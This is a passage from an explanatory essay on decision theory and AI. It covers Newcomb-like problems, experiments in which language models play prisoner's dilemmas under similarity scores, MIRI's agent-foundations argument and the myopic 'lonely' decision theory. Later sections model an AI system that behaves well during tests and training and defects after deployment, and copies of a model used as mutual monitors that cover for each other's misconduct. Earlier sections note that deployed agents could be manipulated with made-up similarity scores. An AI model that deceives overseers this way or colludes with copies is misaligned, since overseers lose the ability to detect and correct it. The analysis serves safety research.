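This increases with *p* when *α* is above 0.55, so the best policy is always to take one box above that accuracy and always to take both below it. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent did about as well as possible at each accuracy. With a 90% accurate predictor, the best policy averages $9, while always taking both boxes averages $2.

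The agent had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the beginning, calculated the value of each policy on a list and chose the best, so this was not a test of learning. The result shows that policy selection works when someone supplies a correct model of the predictor. Aryal and colleagues describe the agent as outperforming classical decision theory agents, but they didn't run any on this game. They argue that a causal agent would take both boxes, and they accept that an evidential agent would take one, though they think it would do so for the wrong reason.

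They did run Bayesian agents on a task without a predictor. Each agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one paying 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying lever also had a chance of costing 1,000. The table gives the median shortfall from the best policy for agents that always took the lever they rated higher:

| Worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's initial estimate | Bayesian shortfall | Infra-Bayesian shortfall |
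|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Preparing for the worst protected the infra-Bayesian agent from a bad initial estimate, but made it do worse when the world was usually safe. Neither result is relevant to whether an agent should take one box.

### Asking language models

Language models learn from text that includes arguments for both standard theories. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez compiled a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems to test language models. The questions cover both capability, such as working out what a theory recommends, and attitude, meaning which theory a model favours. More capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations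 of Claude Opus 4.7.

This does not support the evidential theory, because more capable models also differ in their training, which could affect their attitudes. Philosophers who specialize in decision theory lean the other way, towards taking both boxes.

Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as earlier: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and that the other agent had the same information and made decisions in a way that was a given percentage similar to its own. They defined this as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. (An earlier prompt just said "you are X% similar to your opponent", which the models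 interpreted in at least three different ways.) They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and took ten samples from each model at each step.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, they behaved very differently:

| Model | As the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Goes from always defecting to always cooperating, with a sharp switch |
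| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Makes the same change more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also goes from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never above that score |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two acts throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

The six models in the first three rows began to cooperate every time at scores between 60% and 80%.

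### How the models reasoned

Many of the models' written explanations treat the score *s* as the probability that the other player will make the same choice for the same reasons. Otherwise, the other player decides independently and cooperates with some probability *c*. The expected payoffs are then:

- cooperating: 2*s* + 2*c*(1 − *s*)
- defecting: *s* + (1 + 2*c*)(1 − *s*)

Cooperating is better by 2*s* − 1, so a model that reasons this way should cooperate when the score is above 50%, whatever *c* is. This agrees with the earlier threshold for the same payoffs, which was a 75% average probability that the two players match. An independent player matches by accident half the time, averaged over the two acts, so a 50% score corresponds to a 75% chance of a match.

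Some of the models' behaviour fits this calculation well. When Kundu and colleagues made the other player's cooperation worth 3 or 7 points more, the threshold dropped to 20% or 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated nearly every time once scores reached 10–30%. When Gemini reasoned more before answering, it switched sharply at about 50%.

Claude Haiku's explanations were less consistent. In one sample with a similarity score of 80%, it calculated expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which assumes that an opponent who doesn't match will do the opposite. In a sample with a score of 100%, it argued that both players would see that defecting dominates, so both would defect. GPT-5.4 mini made the same argument at 100%. So a model that accepts dominance reasoning can treat perfect similarity as a reason to expect the other player to defect.

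Kundu and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, classify the reasons in the models' explanations. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model. The argument that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations, while concern for the players' combined payoff was rare. So the models seem to have cooperated mostly out of self-interest, which the prompt told them to pursue. A written explanation may not reflect what produced a choice, but the models' responses to changed payoffs also suggest self-interest.

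### Coin tosses and other controls

If the models were responding to evidence about the other player, they should have ignored scores that contained no such evidence. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling the models where the score supposedly came from. Seven of the ten sources were existing question sets on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and expert knowledge. Another was behaviour in the same kind of game. The other two were random sequences of coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent.

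The source of the similarity scores made little difference, although the prompt encouraged the models to consider its relevance. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.4 mini can't show whether the source matters, because similarity scores never affected it. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random sequences as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the random score was 100%. Gemini and Claude cooperated because of high random scores. No version of evidential decision theory recommends that, because matching coin tosses are not evidence of how the other player will choose.

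The prompt's wording also affected the models' choices. Calling two agents 10% different should mean the same as calling them 90% similar. Gemini chose much the same way under both wordings, but Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Finally, Kundu and colleagues had the five models play each other with similarity scores based on their actual answers to 150 questions from each of four sets. In one condition, the score was usually the percentage of answers that agreed. In another, each model estimated the similarity itself after reading the other's answers and reasoning. An average payoff of 1 would mean everyone defected, and 2 would mean everyone cooperated.

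| Questions | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers to the expert questions differed so much that the models nearly always defected after seeing the agreement score. When they judged their similarity for themselves, they thought they were much more alike and did better. But a high score doesn't guarantee cooperation, because GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score. A model that trusts a high score and cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini gets nothing.

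### Conduct when something is at stake

The points in these games were worth nothing outside the prompt, and the models had no reason to look for ways to exploit the other player's trust. Carlsmith said he would cooperate with a near-copy only if the correlation held under the real incentives. Agreement on a personality test is weak evidence of that. Two models might give the same answers about moral dilemmas and still act differently when one can gain money or access by defecting.

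An experimenter also can't tell from this game which theory a cooperating model follows, because evidential and functional decision theory both recommend cooperating with a sufficiently similar player. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need a game like the letter about the scandal, where only an evidential reasoner pays, or Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where only a functional reasoner leaves the $1,000. Even then, a model might recognise the puzzle and repeat an answer from its training text.

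The results show that several current models can use the correlation between players as a reason to cooperate, and that they adjust to the payoffs when they do, but only when the prompt raises the subject. An agent's behavior in a real negotiation may therefore depend heavily on what it has been told about the other side. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with made-up similarity scores, and the coin-toss results suggest that some models would be easy to fool.

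## What the failures imply for building a superintelligence

Nobody chose a decision theory for the language models in those experiments. In a 2014 talk at Purdue, Soares asked whether there is a formal theory of rationality that people would want a superintelligence to use. In the abstract, published by MIRI, he warned that humanity's fate could one day depend on such a machine's choices. He concluded that our understanding of decision theories is "inadequate for the construction of a superintelligence".

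### The argument in steps

Combined with Soares and Fallenstein's paper, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence will face situations that its designers never tested or imagined, and a bad decision in one of them could be catastrophic.
2. To be confident about those situations, the designers need to understand why its way of deciding is a good one. That requires a precise account of what a good decision is.
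3. Causal and evidential decision theory don't provide this account, because each recommends bad decisions in some predicted-choice games.
4. A machine that started out with either theory would not reliably correct it.
5. Nobody has fully worked out a replacement.
6. So people don't yet understand decisions well enough to build a superintelligence.

This point is different from a warning not to install causal or evidential decision theory in a powerful machine. Many causal theorists could accept that warning, because their own rule can favour building a machine that takes one box.

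No real machine could follow causal decision theory exactly, because the theory assumes complete knowledge of the world and compares every possible act. A real machine would use shortcuts that approximate some ideal, and Soares and Fallenstein object that designers don't know which ideal it should approximate. This objection goes beyond the warning that standard decision theories lose in predicted-choice games. Telling designers to use policy selection would answer the warning but not the objection, because they would still need a way to work out what happens under each policy.

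### Why testing might not be enough

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate unforeseen solutions with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best, to evolve a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts that seemed relevant.

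Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, infer that even extensive testing can't justify enough confidence in a superintelligence. The example partly supports them, because it shows that success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. But the experimenters discovered the radio by running the algorithm on real hardware, not through a better theory.

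For the second step, Soares and Fallenstein compare decision-making with chess. An ideal chess program would follow every line of play to its end and work backwards to find the best move now. No computer could finish that calculation, but without the idea of it, programmers would struggle to explain why any practical shortcut should work. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. He lacked the idea of the ideal calculation, which Claude Shannon described in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description of good decisions in general.

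Soares and Fallenstein concede that engineers have often built things before anyone had the theory, and argue only that this is the wrong order when mistakes could kill people. A more serious difficulty is that defining the ideal is only half of what they ask for. Designers also need to know why they can expect a particular system to meet that ideal, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that work would have to wait for practical systems. Training has made the second half harder, since nobody writes the rule that a trained network follows. With a complete theory, developers would know which choices to look for in a model, but they would still have to find out whether the model makes them.

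The chess comparison is also imperfect, because chess players agree on what winning is, whereas causal theorists and policy selectors disagree about whether the hitchhiker should pay the driver. A designer who chooses the machine's rule before any prediction is made doesn't have to settle this disagreement, since both sides would tell her to compare the values of policies. The third step therefore holds for her even if causal decision theory is right about which acts are rational.

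The fourth step holds in a limited form. A machine that uses causal decision theory would fix most of the fault if it could rewrite itself early enough, but anyone who used information from before the rewrite could still exploit it, as in Retro Blackmail.

On the fifth step, Soares and Fallenstein have support from Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher on the other side of the debate. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, she said that she was a causal decision theorist. She doubted that anybody had written up functional, timeless or updateless decision theory with the precision and rigour that philosophers expect, and she couldn't tell whether they were real competitors or intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one. This seems a little harsh on functional decision theory, whose formula Yudkowsky and Soares had published the year before. But the formula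 relies on logical counterfactuals that nobody has defined satisfactorily, so her doubt is still a good reason not to treat the theory as a finished design.

### How common are these games?

Predicted-choice games matter more to a designer the more often they come up. Soares thinks they are the norm in human life, because people reveal how they make decisions through their faces, posture and habits, and others act on what they notice. Greaves also doesn't consider predicting a choice science fiction. As an example, she predicted that her interviewer would drink some coffee within ten minutes.

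One of Soares's examples is a job interview. The candidate comes across as either confident or shy, and then acts boldly or timidly:

| | Acts boldly | Acts timidly |
|---|---|---|
| Comes across as confident | Gets the job, worth $100,000 | Gets the job, worth $100,000 |
| Comes across as shy | Gets laughed at, worth −$10 | Doesn't get the job, worth $0 |

Let *c* be her probability that she has come across as confident. The causal rule scores acting boldly at 100,000*c* − 10(1 − *c*) and acting timidly at 100,000*c*, so under that rule she should be timid. But people come across as shy when they know they will be timid and as confident when they know they will be bold, so the policy of being timid is worth nothing and the policy of being bold is worth $100,000.

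DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that most everyday examples stop being Newcomb-like once we account for what the person knows about herself. During the interview, the candidate knows how she feels and how she is reasoning. As in the tickle defence, given that knowledge, a sudden act of boldness is no further evidence about the impression she has already made. Resolving to be bold before the interview would cause her to be more confident, so the causal rule recommends it.

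He treats Soares's other examples similarly. A poker player who controls her expression simply causes her opponents to see what she wants them to see. When someone's face reveals that she might betray a friend, seriously considering the betrayal may have caused the expression.

The tickle defence is weaker here than it seems. It shows that the evidential rule agrees with the causal rule once the interview has begun, but under both rules the candidate should then be timid, just as the hitchhiker should not pay once she is in the city. DiGiovanni's point about resolutions is stronger. A candidate who can make and keep a resolution won't lose, whichever theory led her to make it. Soares agrees that a causal reasoner would bind herself if she saw the interview coming, but says she would no longer be reasoning causally when she kept the resolution. DiGiovanni answers that by then she has removed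 the timid option, so keeping the resolution doesn't violate the causal rule.

DiGiovanni therefore seems mostly right about people, who rarely face a one-off choice where the theories give different advice and the correlation is strong enough to matter. Soares himself notes that honour, reputation and a liking for fairness help people handle many such situations. But other people still respond to how a person decides, and a machine might face the same response without any of those human habits.

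### Copies, readable code and trial runs

A developer can run many instances of the same model at once. If two of them receive the same input and use no randomness, they are closer to Carlsmith's deterministic twins than any two people could be. So although a prisoner's dilemma against a copy is far-fetched for a human, a developer could easily set one up for a model.

Other parties may also be able to read a machine's code. This exposes it to blackmail, but it can also help, and DiGiovanni points out that causal agents can take advantage of it. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player submits a program that can read the other's, a player could submit this one:

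```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 2. A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets only 1, because this causes the other program to detect the difference and defect too. A causal agent therefore has an ordinary reason not to switch. The exact comparison is fragile (an extra space would make it fail), but DiGiovanni cites more robust versions. These don't help two copies that can't read each other's programs. They may also be hard to apply to a trained network, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are readable but not easy to interpret.

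What anyone with the weights can do is run the model and watch. Developers do this before they release it, which puts them in roughly the position of the driver in the desert. In an invented example, release is worth 10 units to a system with goals of its own, and misbehaving after release would add *g*. The developers release the system only if their tests lead them to expect good behaviour, and the tests are right nine times in ten. The policy values are:

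- behave after release: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- misbehave after release: 0.1 × (10 + *g*)

Misbehaving is the better policy only if *g* is above 80, so a system that selects policies behaves below that threshold. A causal system that is sure it has already passed its last test misbehaves for any *g* above zero. Policy selection is therefore safer when *g* is between zero and 80, but a superintelligence might be able to gain far more than that by misbehaving. A system that selects policies would then be no safer than a causal one, even though it makes better decisions.

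### What an aligned causal reasoner would lose

Someone who shares most of MIRI's worries about AI could still think decision theory is a minor part of the problem. Suppose a superintelligence is *aligned*, meaning it reliably pursues goals that are good for people, but follows causal decision theory. It would soon adopt the successor rule that protects it against later predictors. If it were the first superintelligence, it might also be able to prevent any serious rival from appearing. On this view, it would still bring about a good outcome, and researchers would do better to work on giving it the right goals.

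Soares and Fallenstein argue that the right goals are not enough, because their causal agent favours cooperation before it is copied and defection afterwards, even though its goals stay the same. They are right, but their example doesn't show how much a well-meaning machine would actually lose.

In a 2018 online discussion, Yudkowsky used the ultimatum game to argue that a causal agent can't always avoid exploitation by rewriting itself. One agent proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Suppose a causal agent makes the proposal to a rival that will predictably refuse anything less than $9.99. The causal agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. Rewriting itself doesn't help if it regards the rival's policy as already fixed, because then no successor it could build would get a better deal. The rival adopted that policy because it worked out that the causal agent would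 reason this way. Yudkowsky concludes that such a rival could take nearly all the gains from any trade with the causal agent.

The loss could be enormous if the superintelligence and a rival were bargaining over a large part of the future. But the rival would need comparable power and enough knowledge of the superintelligence's origins to tell a causal agent's successor from any other machine. The successor would have a reason to hide those origins. If the first superintelligence prevents rivals from arising, it doesn't face the problem.

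Yudkowsky thought a causal agent might be adequate for a *first* powerful machine with a limited job, provided it reasoned only about things near it in space, time and probability, lacked general superintelligence, and could not rewrite itself freely. He still wanted its designers to understand the better theory so that they would know which restrictions it needed.

DiGiovanni doubts that even a better decision theory would solve bargaining problems. An agent that insists on a fair split can't assume that others will too, because machines from different developers may model the situation differently even if they accept the same decision theory. Each agent also has an incentive to commit to a demand before it learns the other's. If both do this, they may make incompatible demands and end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

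### Leaving the problem to the machine

Soares and Fallenstein considered what designers should do if they need a decision-maker before the theory is ready. Their fallback is to have the system work out which decision theory humans would have wanted with more time, instead of relying on its own judgement. The designers would still have to trust the system to make that one decision well, using whatever decision procedure it already had.

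Even if designers started with causal decision theory, they would still have to fit the machine's act into a causal graph, including side effects such as the machine overheating when an act takes a lot of computation.

In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argue that some tasks are easier to delegate to machines than others. An automated engineer could do useful work on computer vision even if its own vision was poor. But asking a machine for good ways to revise beliefs would be much harder if nobody had yet discovered probability theory, because people wouldn't know exactly what they were asking for. This argument is persuasive where nobody can check the answer. It has less force for the mathematical parts of decision theory, where people can verify a machine's proof, although verifying it wouldn't show whether they had posed the right question.

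A commenter called interstice argued to DiGiovanni that bargaining and decision theory can be delegated to future AIs, because they look like technical problems, and future AIs will be better at those than people are and will know more about the situations they face. DiGiovanni agrees that some of the work can wait, but less of it than interstice thinks. The first capable systems might make commitments before they had reflected on the danger, or their developers might build in a bad commitment. He also doubts that there is one right decision theory that all AIs would converge on. If there isn't, AIs could reason well by their own standards and still be less cautious than people would like.

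At a minimum, he would tell AIs to be careful with such problems when they might have to decide without consulting people. This seems sensible even if one rejects the rest of the argument, but people must know enough to give useful advice when consulted.

### A theory designed to lose

Developers who train a system have to decide which behaviour to encourage in these games, even though advice about which decision theory to install is of little direct use to them. It isn't obvious that they should want the system to win. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a decision theory that deliberately gives up some wins.

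Researchers were worried about deception, especially by a system that behaves well only while it is watched. Such deception takes planning, so they looked for a *myopic* agent, one that does the obvious best thing now instead of biding its time. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, had already discussed an agent that cares only about the present step. If such an agent's job were to imitate a person, it would never imitate badly now to make the person easier to imitate later.

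LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. The agent draws its causal graph as usual, then cuts the last arrow in every path from its own choice to another agent's choice. It treats the other agent's choice as following fixed probabilities. "Other agents" includes people, copies and its own future self. The agent may know that it influences them, but it ignores this when it decides.

Shimi and Hubinger illustrate the effect with a game in which an agent passes through training and then deployment without being able to tell which stage it is in. In the simplest version there is one stage of each. Defecting in training earns 1, and the game ends because the overseer has caught it. Cooperating in training earns nothing but leads to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns nothing. If the agent cooperates with probability *p* at each stage, its expected payoff is

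$$(1-p) + 4p(1-p) = 1 + 3p - 4p^2$$

This is highest, at about 1.56, when *p* is 3/8. (Shimi and Hubinger say that in most analyses a causal agent defects one third of the time, but with the payoffs they list, the best policy defects five eighths of the time.) So the agent does best by cooperating often enough to get through training and defecting later.

A lonely agent assumes that nothing it does can affect the overseer. As far as it can tell, its choice makes no difference in training, so it considers only deployment and always defects. The overseer therefore catches it in training, and it earns 1. It loses the game by about 0.56, but this helps its designers, who find out about its goals before they deploy it.

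A lonely agent would be severely limited. Shimi and Hubinger admit that it couldn't even ask a person to open a door, since it doesn't believe asking would make any difference. A commenter pointed out that, for the same reason, it would be indifferent to rewards that a person hands out. Shimi and Hubinger hope to use such agents mainly to simulate people's reasoning, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

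The protection also depends on the agent's model of the world marking which things are agents. If the agent represents a person as a collection of mechanical parts, none of which counts as an agent, it will be as willing to deceive her as any causal reasoner. The agent can also still pursue some long-term plans, and might start building a factory if it already expected its future self to continue the work.

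Functional decision theory has the agent count connections that the causal rule ignores, while the lonely rule has it ignore influence that the causal rule counts. Which is preferable may depend on whether developers trust the agent's goals. Suppose they use one copy of a model to check another's work. If both copies are functional agents with bad goals, each might overlook the other's misconduct without communicating, because each expects the other to reason the same way. Cooperating with a copy counts as success in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it would be a failure of oversight. Causal or lonely agents wouldn't have that reason to cover for each other.

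Later researchers have applied the idea of myopia to training itself. David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed one such method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, in an interview with Filan (2025). It trains a system to choose each action based on how good a person thinks it is overall, so that the system doesn't learn multi-step plans for exploiting flaws in its reward. The person can still consider long-term effects. Like the lonely rule, this method deliberately narrows which consequences shape the system's choices, but it doesn't require anyone to write down a decision theory.

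### What MIRI says now

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, posted as So8res, Soares also rejects the idea that agents with better decision theories would be friendly to everyone. For example, he disputes the suggestion that a superintelligence with worthless goals might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Yudkowsky helped edit the post and wrote a few of its paragraphs. Both still want an aligned machine to decide well, but they don't expect a better decision theory to produce alignment.

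MIRI has largely moved away from this research. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) says that it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and started turning to public awareness and governance in 2023. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time. That August, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) reported that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that other researchers now use to think about agency.

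MIRI attributes the change to a shortage of time, which is compatible with the 2014 argument. If people don't understand decisions well enough to build a superintelligence, they can try to understand them better or put off building one. Soares and Fallenstein were hopeful that the understanding would come before anyone needed it. By March 2026, according to a copy of MIRI's research page saved by Longterm Wiki, MIRI was instead trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI models through discussions with policymakers.
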